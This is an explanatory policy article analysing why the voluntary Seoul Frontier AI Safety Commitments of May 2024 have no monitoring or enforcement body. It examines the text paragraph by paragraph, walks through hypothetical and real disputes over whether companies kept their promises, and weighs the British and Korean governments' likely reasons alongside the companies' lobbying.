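# Why the Seoul AI summit commitments have no monitoring or enforcement body

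## What the Seoul commitments say about oversight

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary promises by AI companies about the severe risks of their most advanced systems. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, and named sixteen companies that had agreed to them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework that explains how it will assess severe risks, what limits it sets on them, and what it will do if a system reaches those limits. The companies also promised to keep risks below the limits and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a system at all. No public body is responsible for checking whether companies keep these promises, and the commitments set no penalty for breaking them.

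### The summits and the signatories

Seoul was the second in a series of AI summits that bring together governments, companies and researchers. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety there, and the participants decided to meet every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The series soon fell behind that schedule. France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the fourth in New Delhi a year later. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

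The summit series has no secretariat, meaning no standing office to keep records between meetings and track what participants promised. Each host makes its own arrangements. For the Geneva summit, the Swiss government chose the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", expects to spend almost six million francs, and put Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

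The summits helped produce AI safety institutes, which are government offices that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley, and the British one is now called the AI Security Institute. By the time of Seoul, as CSIS noted, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced plans for their own, and ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to run the institutes as a network. The institutes have the expertise to check a company's safety work, but their access to models has depended on the companies' consent. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recalled that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, and that three of them had yet to do so, according to Politico in April 2024. When the magazine asked the British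 technology department whether voluntary promises were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

Nine of the sixteen original signatories have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the other seven as Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit, bringing the total to twenty. They were the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The only official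 record of the additions is one line in the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the web page that lists the signatories.

No state is a party to the commitments, which are promises by companies. The governments at Seoul had separate documents. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists three: a declaration by leaders, an annex to it and a statement by ministers.

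### What an oversight system needs

Company accounts are a familiar example of oversight with all its parts in place. British law requires companies to report their finances in a set format by a filing date. A public registrar receives the accounts, and an outside auditor reviews those of larger companies. A court can settle disputes over whether the accounts are true, and companies that file late pay a penalty.

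Monitoring means regularly collecting and checking information on whether somebody is keeping a promise, and enforcement means imposing a consequence on somebody who has broken one. Many systems have monitoring but no enforcement. Enforcement is hard to imagine without monitoring, since nobody would know whom to penalise.

Applied to the Seoul commitments, the same seven parts give the following picture. Roman numerals refer to the numbered paragraphs.

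| Part | Its job | What the Seoul text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | Makes each company account for its conduct | A promise to publish a safety framework (preamble), to be open about implementation, with exceptions (VII), and to explain any role for outsiders (VIII) |
| Fixed format | Makes answers comparable across companies and years | None. Paragraphs I to V list topics, but there is no reporting template, meaning a set of questions that everyone answers |
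| Recipient | Receives the reports | The public, and for confidential detail "trusted actors", including home governments. No one recipient gets everything |
| Reviewer | Compares conduct with the promise | None. Companies assess themselves |
| Deadline | Fixes the date when a report is late | One, for the first framework: the summit in France. No date for anything afterwards |
| Dispute settlement | Decides who is right when a company and its critics disagree | None |
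| Consequence | Makes a breach costly | None |

### The preamble

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier AI responsibly. They also promise to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" through a safety framework "focused on severe risks", which each company must publish before the French summit.

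"Demonstrate" is an odd word here, because a safety framework is mostly a plan for what a company will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. A company can publish an excellent framework and then ignore it, so publishing one doesn't show that the company has followed it, just as a budget in the accounts example wouldn't show what the firm spent.

The deadline for publishing a framework is the firmest commitment in the document, but it applies only once. Companies have no later deadline for reporting how their frameworks performed. The host governments also did not adjust the date for the four companies that joined on 7 February 2025, which, read literally, gave them three days to write their frameworks.

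Because the science is developing, the commitments also allow for companies' approaches to "evolve in the future", and companies that change course will give their reasons in public updates. This flexibility is sensible, since hardly anybody in May 2024 knew how to measure the risk that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a text that fixed the methods of that month would have become outdated. But it also leaves every revision to the company concerned, on the sole condition that the company explains it publicly.

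### Paragraph VI: accountability inside the company

The text groups the commitments under three outcomes. The second is that companies "are accountable for safely developing and deploying" their systems, and it contains only paragraph VI. In that paragraph, the signatories promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V, to keep internal accountability and governance frameworks under review, and to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources.

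The Seoul commitments keep accountability within the firm, whereas normally one party is accountable to another, as a minister is to parliament. Internal accountability has some value, because an employee with a named duty can object when colleagues skip a step. But a firm can easily meet this requirement on paper. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all had provisions on accountability and updates.

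Under Paragraph II, too, companies set the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" and assess whether a model has crossed them. They should take input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate", a phrase that appears four times in the eight paragraphs. A note at the end adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to do this. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an analysis of several AI governance schemes, concludes that self-reporting without outside verification is the only accountability mechanism in the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments, including those made in Seoul.

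### Paragraph VII: transparency with exceptions

Paragraph VII comes closest to a continuing duty to report. Signatories promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement paragraphs I to VI, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal business secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Details that companies keep from the public should still go to trusted actors, such as their home governments or an "appointed body", as appropriate.

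Both exceptions have a real basis. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) would help a thief. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2025) considered how companies might divide public from confidential information in practice. Belfield listed eight kinds of information that a company could disclose before it trains a model, including the expected dates, the computing power, the expected capabilities and the time outside testers will have. On security, a company might state publicly that its protection is good enough to meet the commitments and give its home government the exact level and the details. Some of the items can also be checked against each other. The length of a training run, the computing power and the size of the dataset together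 imply a rough level of capability, so a company that predicted a much lower level would invite questions.

Paragraph VII contains none of this detail. For item after item, Belfield finds both a commercial cost and a public benefit, and insists on weighing them. The paragraph does not specify who should do this, so in practice it falls to the company that holds the information and bears the cost.

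The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. For eleven of the twenty signatories that is the United States, and for three it is China. Britain negotiated the commitments with South Korea and keeps the official list, but it is not the home government of any signatory unless Google DeepMind in London is counted separately from its American parent. A company can still choose to treat the British government as a "trusted actor". The leaders of China and the United Arab Emirates, which are home to five of the companies between them, did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Even if every company shared everything with its home government, the information would be divided among six governments with no agreement to pool it.

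### Paragraph VIII: outsiders, "if at all"

In paragraph VIII, the signatories promise to explain how, "if at all", they involve governments, civil society, academics and the public in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their safety frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks.

Paragraph VIII is the only place in the text that mentions outsiders assessing whether a company adheres to its safety framework. Companies promise only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, so a company could keep this promise by stating that no outsider has ever examined its adherence.

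Companies may add to the Seoul commitments, and some have. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that an independent party should assess whether a company follows its own framework, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. Two years after Seoul, this had not become general practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside assessments of compliance as limited, partly because the frameworks are new, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audit exists.

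### A signatory that publishes nothing

Suppose Company A agrees to the commitments in May 2024 and then does nothing to meet them. When the Paris summit opens on 10 February 2025, the company has no safety framework on its website.

Anyone with a web browser could confirm this breach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on institutions for governing AI, calls checking that companies have published what they promised the easiest kind of monitoring. The wording of the commitments gives Company A few defences. It cannot plead commercial secrecy, because the exceptions in paragraph VII cover details of implementation, while the promise to publish a framework is in the preamble and has no exceptions. It also cannot claim that its approach has evolved, because it has published no update and no reasons.

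Company A's best defence would be that it has no frontier AI. The commitments apply only to general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company whose models trail the leaders might say that it has nothing to demonstrate. OpenAI made a similar argument about a different document in 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that the model was "not a frontier model", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. No one has the authority to reject this defence, though it looks weak for Company A, which had signed a promise about frontier systems a few months before.

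The case is harder to judge if Company A publishes something that may not qualify. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorts signatories into those with a framework and those without. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices. METR put neither on its list of published policies. METR's reading of "focused on severe risks" is reasonable, but IBM or Samsung could adopt another.

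*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments had no framework in November 2025.

### A signatory that loosens a threshold

Company B meets the deadline. Its framework treats the risk as intolerable once a model gives substantial help to a biology graduate who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. A year later, the company revises the framework and raises the threshold to a model that can guide such a person through the entire process. Its next model would have crossed the old threshold but stays below the new one.

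If Company B posts the new version with its reasons, it has met the preamble's requirement. Paragraph IV is of little use to critics, although it contains the strongest promise in the text, which is not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep risks below the thresholds. Company B sets those thresholds itself, so it can keep the promise by moving one in time. The commitments don't require a model to meet the version in force when its training began, and they set no waiting period between a revision and a release.

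A critic could make two arguments from the wording. The first is that the clause on change begins with the evolving state of the science, so it may cover only revisions with scientific grounds, and not a company loosening a threshold to keep up with a rival. That is a fair reading, but the phrase could equally be background rather than a condition. The second is that the clause lets approaches evolve but leaves the outcomes fixed, and the first outcome is that companies "effectively" manage their risks. A threshold could be so loose that nobody would call the result effective, but where that point lies is a matter of judgement, and the text names no one to decide it.

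An outsider with dated copies of both versions could prove the narrower claim that Company B changed the threshold quietly. METR's *Published company policies* keeps such copies, including nine versions for Anthropic, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. But if the first version of a threshold is vague, a reader may not be able to tell whether the second is looser. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

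A real parallel came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. Earlier versions had implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new version drops this language and recasts some of the more demanding security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, while existing safeguards remain. Anthropic publicly defended the change, mainly by arguing that a company that holds back alone falls behind less careful competitors.

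Anthropic gave its reasons, as the Seoul preamble requires, but they were mostly about competition and partly about science. It is debatable whether a framework without a promise to pause still satisfies paragraph IV. Anthropic did keep some thresholds, with protections it promises to maintain whatever its rivals do, and it remains bound by the promise in paragraph IV, to the extent that a voluntary promise is binding, even if its own policy doesn't repeat it. But paragraph IV also calls for explicit processes under which a company continues only if risks stay below its thresholds, and Williams and Freund think it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the protections it kept.

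Outsiders who read the policy closely disagreed about whether the change broke a promise. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did, and that people had relied on the promise, but conceded that the company had technically reserved the right to revise the policy. Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable, partly because an escape clause in the older version had already made the promise conditional.

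### Who could declare a breach

Few parties could judge whether a company has kept the Seoul commitments. The two host governments announced them, but the text gives these governments no later role and no procedure for removing a company from the list of signatories. Home governments may receive information and comment on thresholds. The text does not name the AI safety institutes. METR, journalists and campaigners can publish what they find, but a company is free to disagree with them.

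On 25 March 2025, Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public without a safety report. A six-page report followed three weeks later, and an update on 28 April mentioned outside testers without naming them. In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I of the commitments, on assessing risks before deployment. It also argued that Google had explicitly violated paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments took part in the testing, even when reporters asked.

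The caution about paragraph I is justified. That paragraph requires a company to assess risks before release, which Google said it had done, and the duty to publish is elsewhere in the text. Google had also called the March release "experimental", and the commitments do not define deployment. The complaint about paragraph VIII is stronger, but that paragraph sets no deadline, and in August Google told Nolan that its testers did include the British AI Security Institute. A defender could argue that Google explained this late, five months after the release, but did not breach the commitment.

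In July 2025 a parliamentary question asked the British technology secretary for an assessment of whether Google had complied. In a reply republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Google* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark did not say whether it had. She wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", that the AI Security Institute was in discussion with the major developers, and that the government welcomed Google's latest framework. A companion question asked what the government was doing to make sure that all signatories honoured their promises. The answer, republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was nearly the same but omitted the statement welcoming Google's framework.

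The following month, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The commitments contain no procedure for either side to take the disagreement further.

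## Why the host governments did not create an oversight body

Britain and South Korea do not seem to have explained publicly why the Seoul commitments have no oversight body. Their summit announcements do not show that officials considered and rejected one, and neither government appears to have published a record of the negotiations. A parliamentary debate or a letter to an MP could still contain an answer. The evidence so far is British policy papers from the months before Seoul, statements the hosts and their guests made at the time, and a memo that one of Britain's negotiators co-wrote afterwards.

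Most of the explanations this evidence supports account for the lack of enforcement better than the lack of monitoring. Britain had no legal power to fine a company in California for breaking a voluntary promise. But it could have assigned one official to keep a public web page listing the companies that had published a safety framework.

### Voluntary measures before law

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, in office until July 2024, wanted to try voluntary measures before passing any law on advanced AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces this preference through several earlier governments. In a March 2023 white paper, the government called it "premature" to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. In a speech shortly before the Bletchley summit, Sunak asked how a government could write sensible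 laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He also said that Britain should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". To avoid this, the government set up a public institute to test the models itself.

The UK government set out its policy in more detail in February 2024, three months before Seoul, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a public consultation. It expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most powerful systems, but thought that early rules could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Ministers would therefore consider a law only if they found existing measures inadequate, doubted that "all relevant parties" would carry out their voluntary promises effectively, and concluded that a targeted rule would reduce the risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

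The documents support this explanation more directly than any other. It also accounts well for the absence of penalties, because a government that had just decided against binding rules at home was unlikely to demand penalties at an international summit.

The policy of trying voluntary measures first is much less convincing as a reason for having no monitoring. Ministers could not know whether companies were keeping their promises unless somebody checked, so the policy gave Britain a good reason to set up checks. The government recognised the problem in general terms. It wrote in the February response that "intense competition" between companies would require it to stay vigilant about compliance, and that voluntary measures would be "much harder" to govern if more companies built highly capable systems. The government had asked seven companies for their safety policies before Bletchley, and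 it collected promises from sixteen at Seoul.

The experience with the seven companies may have made officials optimistic. The technology secretary had written to ask for their policies before the Bletchley summit, and all seven published one in time. An official could reasonably have concluded that a letter and a summit date were enough to get a company to publish a document. But companies were slower to keep their more demanding promise about testing before release, which Computer Weekly recalled during the Seoul summit.

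All of this evidence is British, and there is much less on what South Korea wanted. In the UK government's announcement of the commitments, Korean science minister Lee Jong-ho said that South Korea expected companies to implement effective safety measures and was confident that the commitments would become industry best practice. Korean lawmakers were more willing to legislate than British ones. The National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026. The preference for voluntary measures could therefore have come mainly from the British side, but a law passed seven months after the summit is weak evidence of what Korean negotiators wanted in May.

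### No legal power over most signatories

Of the sixteen original signatories, only Naver and Samsung, both Korean, had their headquarters in a host country. Neither host could simply have ordered OpenAI or Zhipu.ai to hand over its test results, which probably explains why the commitments refer to home governments. Britain also had little informal leverage. Ritchie and colleagues observe that it lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets, and China's economic weight.

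Leaders divided responsibility in a similar way in the declaration they signed the same day. They supported each other's efforts to create safety institutes and other institutions, "including supervisory bodies", but only noted the companies' commitments. They apparently left supervision to each country. The governments knew that some countries were better equipped for this than others. Ministers acknowledged "our different domestic capacities" in their own statement the next day, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications republished.

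A country can, however, regulate what foreign companies sell to its residents. The EU was completing its AI Act in the spring of 2024, and the act covers powerful models on the European market wherever their developers are based. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the British government had proposed a new clause for a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, even if the companies are abroad. The government could have asked Parliament for such powers earlier, though hardly in the few months before the Seoul summit.

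The larger weakness of this explanation is that companies can consent to monitoring, so the hosts did not need jurisdiction to propose it. The hosts persuaded sixteen companies to agree to eight paragraphs that no law required. They could have proposed a ninth, under which each company would send an annual report to a named office, though the companies might have refused.

The phrase "appointed body" in paragraph VII suggests that the drafters had considered who might receive such reports, but the text does not identify this body or specify who should appoint it. Perhaps the negotiators meant to let each government choose its own, or could not agree on one.

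### An institute that tests models

The British AI Safety Institute was the obvious candidate to review the companies' frameworks, since it had technical staff and a working relationship with the leading developers. But the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute was "not a regulator", would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would share information with companies through voluntary channels.

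The February 2024 response said that if the institute found a dangerous capability in a model, it would, where appropriate, discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's existing risk managers and regulators. The institute would not certify any model as "safe", because the government doubted that the available tests could justify such a verdict.

South Korea had no AI safety institute when the summit took place in May 2024. Lee spoke of companies building networks with the "AI Safety Institute" in the future, and the Korean institute opened that November. The delay matters less than it might seem, because the companies had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and by then both hosts had an institute that could have read them.

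The British institute's remit explains why it did not regulate the companies, but comparing their published documents with their promises would not have been regulation. In 2023 the government had suggested that the institute might develop ways to verify compliance with British or foreign rules, and that it could act as a "trusted intermediary" for sensitive information. Ministers had written the remit only six months before Seoul and could have added to it. The remit is therefore better understood as a result of Britain's preference for voluntary measures than as a separate cause.

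The institute's dependence on the companies for access to unreleased models may have been a more practical obstacle. If it published a report criticising a company for a weak safety framework, the company might be less helpful the next time the institute asked for a new model.

*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Guardian report that British officials feared a new regulator could end the institute's early access to American systems. No document shows that the same fear influenced the Seoul commitments. The fear would have been reasonable in May 2024, though, when the institute was still waiting for most of the access that developers had promised.

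### A summit series without members or staff

As the Bletchley meeting was closing in November 2023, the British government announced that South Korea would host the next summit, according to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. That left the hosts a little over six months to prepare a leaders' session, a ministers' meeting and an agreement with companies on several continents.

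The host governments also had no organisation to build on. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an AI governance group at Oxford University, describes how governments usually create an organisation first, by treaty or agreement, and its secretariat then arranges the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits began without one, and each host decided whom to invite. To make the summit series itself responsible for monitoring, the negotiators would have had to create an office, fund it and agree on who would control it.

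The memo is the closest thing to an insider's account of these choices. Henry de Zoete, one of its four primary authors, was the prime minister's adviser on AI until July 2024. He led Britain's approach to AI, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute, and was Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. Representatives of earlier summits' organisers also took part in a workshop that informed the memo.

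Velasco and colleagues conclude that the lack of formal structures "encouraged this initial buy-in" from participants. They reason that formal structures require governments to give up some autonomy and pay for a process they do not fully control. A host that can shape a summit around its own priorities has more reason to involve its head of government, and negotiators can use the resulting publicity to get promises from other participants. Rules on membership, procedure and follow-up would have brought continuity, but they might have deterred some of the governments whose attendance made the summits important. Velasco and colleagues still thought that by 2025 the series needed more structure, including a small permanent team, and noted that a secretariat could track commitments between meetings.

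The argument is plausible, and de Zoete was in a good position to know what had worked. But the authors were partly assessing their own achievements, and two of them worked at Google DeepMind, which belongs to a signatory. They also had only two completed summits as evidence and no formal AI summit series to compare them with. They concede that the high-level support might have come from the determination of particular leaders rather than the flexible format.

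The memo by Velasco and colleagues also mainly explains why governments joined an informal series of meetings, not why the Seoul commitments have no monitoring body. A government might dislike a permanent secretariat with its own budget but have no objection to sixteen companies filling in a form once a year. The memo does not report that the hosts discussed and dropped a monitoring body for the commitments, although de Zoete would probably have known if they had.

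Governments could find staff for summit projects they wanted to last, as they did for the *International AI Safety Report*. At Bletchley, the participating countries agreed to commission this scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Britain housed the report's secretariat in its new institute, representatives of the participating countries joined an advisory panel, and an interim version was ready for Seoul. A small team to follow the companies' promises would have needed fewer people. But it would have been more controversial than a science report that makes no policy recommendations, because a list of companies that had missed their deadline would have embarrassed some of the summit's most important guests.

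The organisers may also have thought that the next summit would be enough of a check. Velasco and colleagues credit the regular meetings with keeping participants accountable, citing the companies' promise in Seoul to present their frameworks in Paris. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in the hosts' announcement that the company looked forward to discussing its framework there. Having to present to an audience on a set date does put some pressure on a company to finish its work. But this arrangement relied on the next host, France, to ask which companies had delivered, and France was free to set a different agenda.

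### Companies from China and the Emirates

The hosts were especially proud that the signatories came from so many regions. In their announcement, they called the agreement a "historic first" for companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and Sunak began his statement with the same point. A stricter text might have attracted companies from fewer regions.

Chinese participation had been important to Sunak's team since before Bletchley. Ritchie and colleagues recount that hawks in the Conservative Party opposed inviting Beijing, but the team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and its representatives took part in the discussions at Seoul. However, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* does not list China among the governments that signed the ministers' statement. Zhipu.ai's signature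 therefore gave the hosts a Chinese company on one of the summit's main agreements when they could not get the Chinese government to sign.

Any reviewer available in May 2024 would have been awkward for a Chinese company. The British and American institutes belonged to governments that regarded China as a rival. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which prepared the network of institutes, lists neither China nor the United Arab Emirates among its participants. Velasco and colleagues warn that China could feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on this network. They raise a similar problem with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that already provides secretariats for other forums but does not include China. The negotiators referred each company to its own home government, which avoided asking Zhipu.ai to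 report to the British or American government.

The link between Chinese participation and the lack of monitoring is an inference. There is no public evidence that Zhipu.ai or the two Emirati companies objected to an oversight body, or that the hosts weakened the text for their sake. The Emirati government signed the ministers' statement, which included a plan to work on common risk thresholds, so it was willing to cooperate on at least some of these questions.

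American precedent also counts against this explanation. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary safety promises from a group of American companies, also without a monitoring body, so commitments can evidently be loose even when no Chinese or Emirati company is involved. The wish to include such companies may still have ruled out some designs, such as review by the British institute, but it would not have prevented the hosts from publishing a simple record of who had met the deadline.

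### No agreed standard for a good framework

The day after the companies promised to set their own thresholds, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to start developing shared ones, with proposals to follow before the French summit. The companies had therefore signed before governments agreed on when a risk becomes severe. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that the thresholds had no common, precise definition.

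Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, presented this as a two-part plan. Companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together to determine where risks become severe.

If a reviewer had compared two frameworks in early 2025, one company might have promised to stop if its model gave substantial help to a biology graduate trying to make a pathogen, and the other only if its model could help a complete beginner. The reviewer could have said that the thresholds differed, but would have had no agreed basis for calling either unacceptable. The tests for whether a model had crossed a threshold were also immature. This is a strong argument against creating a body in 2024 with the power to pass or fail frameworks, even if the hosts had had plenty of money, staff and legal authority.

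A reviewer could have worked without shared thresholds by checking only whether each company's framework covered the items listed in Paragraphs I to V of the commitments. Anyone can make this check, and METR and Stelling's team later made detailed comparisons of this kind without any official role.

Britain also had a possible starting point for a reporting template, a guide to nine "emerging processes" for AI safety that the government had published before Bletchley. The processes included testing for dangerous capabilities, sharing information with governments, protecting model weights and letting outsiders report vulnerabilities. In February 2024 the government promised to update the guide by the end of the year. Officials could have turned it into a set of questions for the signatories. Some of the questions would have been poor, given how little anybody knew. But comparable answers from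 sixteen companies would have helped governments develop a common standard, so the lack of a standard was a weak reason not to collect them.

### Britain's promised AI bill

Some of the people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected laws to follow. Bengio said the voluntary commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, thought it helped "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The hosts included both statements in their own announcement, publicizing the view that voluntary promises would be insufficient.

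Computer Weekly also asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department's spokesperson said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and praised the range of countries represented and the precedent for global standards, but did not say when or under what conditions the department would seek mandatory rules.

Six weeks after the summit, the Labour Party won the general election. Its manifesto had promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's programme for Parliament, but did not commit to introducing a bill in the first session.

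Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing foreign investment, particularly from American companies that could easily invest elsewhere. In opposition, Peter Kyle had attacked Sunak as an "inaction man" who would not regulate, but as technology secretary he called for "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that spend more on innovation than the British state does.

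By October 2026, Andy Burnham's UK government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. A few days later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

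The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, an existing proposal to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes could cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and the risk of autonomous systems escaping human oversight. The clause on foreign AI companies that Smith described is an amendment to the same bill. If Parliament passes it, Britain could gain some of the inspection powers it lacked at Seoul, though through a cybersecurity law rather than the promised bill on powerful models.

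On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a separate law on frontier AI. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away. According to Constantin, Reynolds also told the BBC that no country could pass such a law on its own and that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it tried. He opposed even a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, which the head of the intelligence service MI6 had recently said should become the norm.

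Reynolds's fear has some basis, since a company could decide that the British market is not worth an extra set of rules. But his argument applies to legal duties, and it does not explain why Britain should refrain from checking promises companies have already made. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagreed with Reynolds even about legal duties, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

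## What the companies wanted and how much it counted

The host governments could announce only the promises that companies were willing to make, so the lack of a monitoring body may simply reflect what the companies would accept. Several signatories did prefer loose arrangements in 2023 and 2024, but it is much harder to show that this preference shaped the Seoul text. The companies' press statements, requests to lawmakers and conduct when Britain wanted to test their models also do not always match.

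### Statements for the press

Thirteen of the sixteen original signatories supplied statements for the UK government's announcement on the first day of the summit. Six of the statements came from large American developers, including Google through its London laboratory, Google DeepMind.

| Company | What the statement emphasised | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flexibility: "refining approaches alongside the science" | Collaboration with governments and other laboratories, but no checks |
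| Microsoft | Flexibility: the industry must keep adapting its policies and frameworks | Not mentioned |
| Amazon | Transparency about managing risks and "honoring their global commitments" | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Open-source models and the "streamlining of international initiatives" | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic | Its own policies and testing | External experts who help to make its models safe |
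| Google DeepMind | Best practices and the value of summits | Not mentioned |

None of the six asked for anyone to check whether companies were keeping their promises. Amazon came closest, because being open about honouring its commitments would require some form of reporting, but Amazon would still write the report itself. Meta did not mention the commitments.

IBM was more favourable to law than these six, and endorsed "effective regulation coupled with corporate accountability". Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that had not signed the commitments, was the only person in the announcement to mention third-party evaluators.

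These statements are weak evidence of what the companies wanted. Press officers write such quotations to celebrate an agreement, so even a company that privately wanted an inspector would have been unlikely to mention the lack of one.

By the time of the summit, all six companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. After Bletchley, its executive director, Chris Meserole, had called for "clear standards and best practices for frontier AI safety", according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). At Seoul he said he looked forward to working with industry, government and scientists "to turn the commitments into practice".

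The Forum was a sensible place to develop standards, because its members ran the most advanced models and knew what the tests could and couldn't detect. It was less promising as a monitor, because ten of the sixteen signatories did not belong to it, and an organisation funded by its members' fees would find it awkward to announce that one of them had broken a commitment.

### Requests to lawmakers

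Companies were more specific when lawmakers were considering a binding law. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. A year earlier, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI had argued in a paper for European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, a label that would have brought much stricter duties. The two positions are compatible, because Altman was mostly concerned with future systems. But an agency that Congress might never create placed no burden on OpenAI, whereas the European law would apply to products it was already selling.

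The French developer Mistral AI lobbied for light regulation of the models underlying AI products. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. The same companies were offered something similar at Seoul six months later. The EU rejected the proposal, and the final AI Act places legal duties on the developers and allows the European Commission to fine them.

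During the Seoul summit, California's legislature was considering a safety bill, SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, wrote in its newsletter that the bill would require companies to certify that they had assessed and reduced catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Companies that broke the law could be sued. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill that summer, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government rather than the states.

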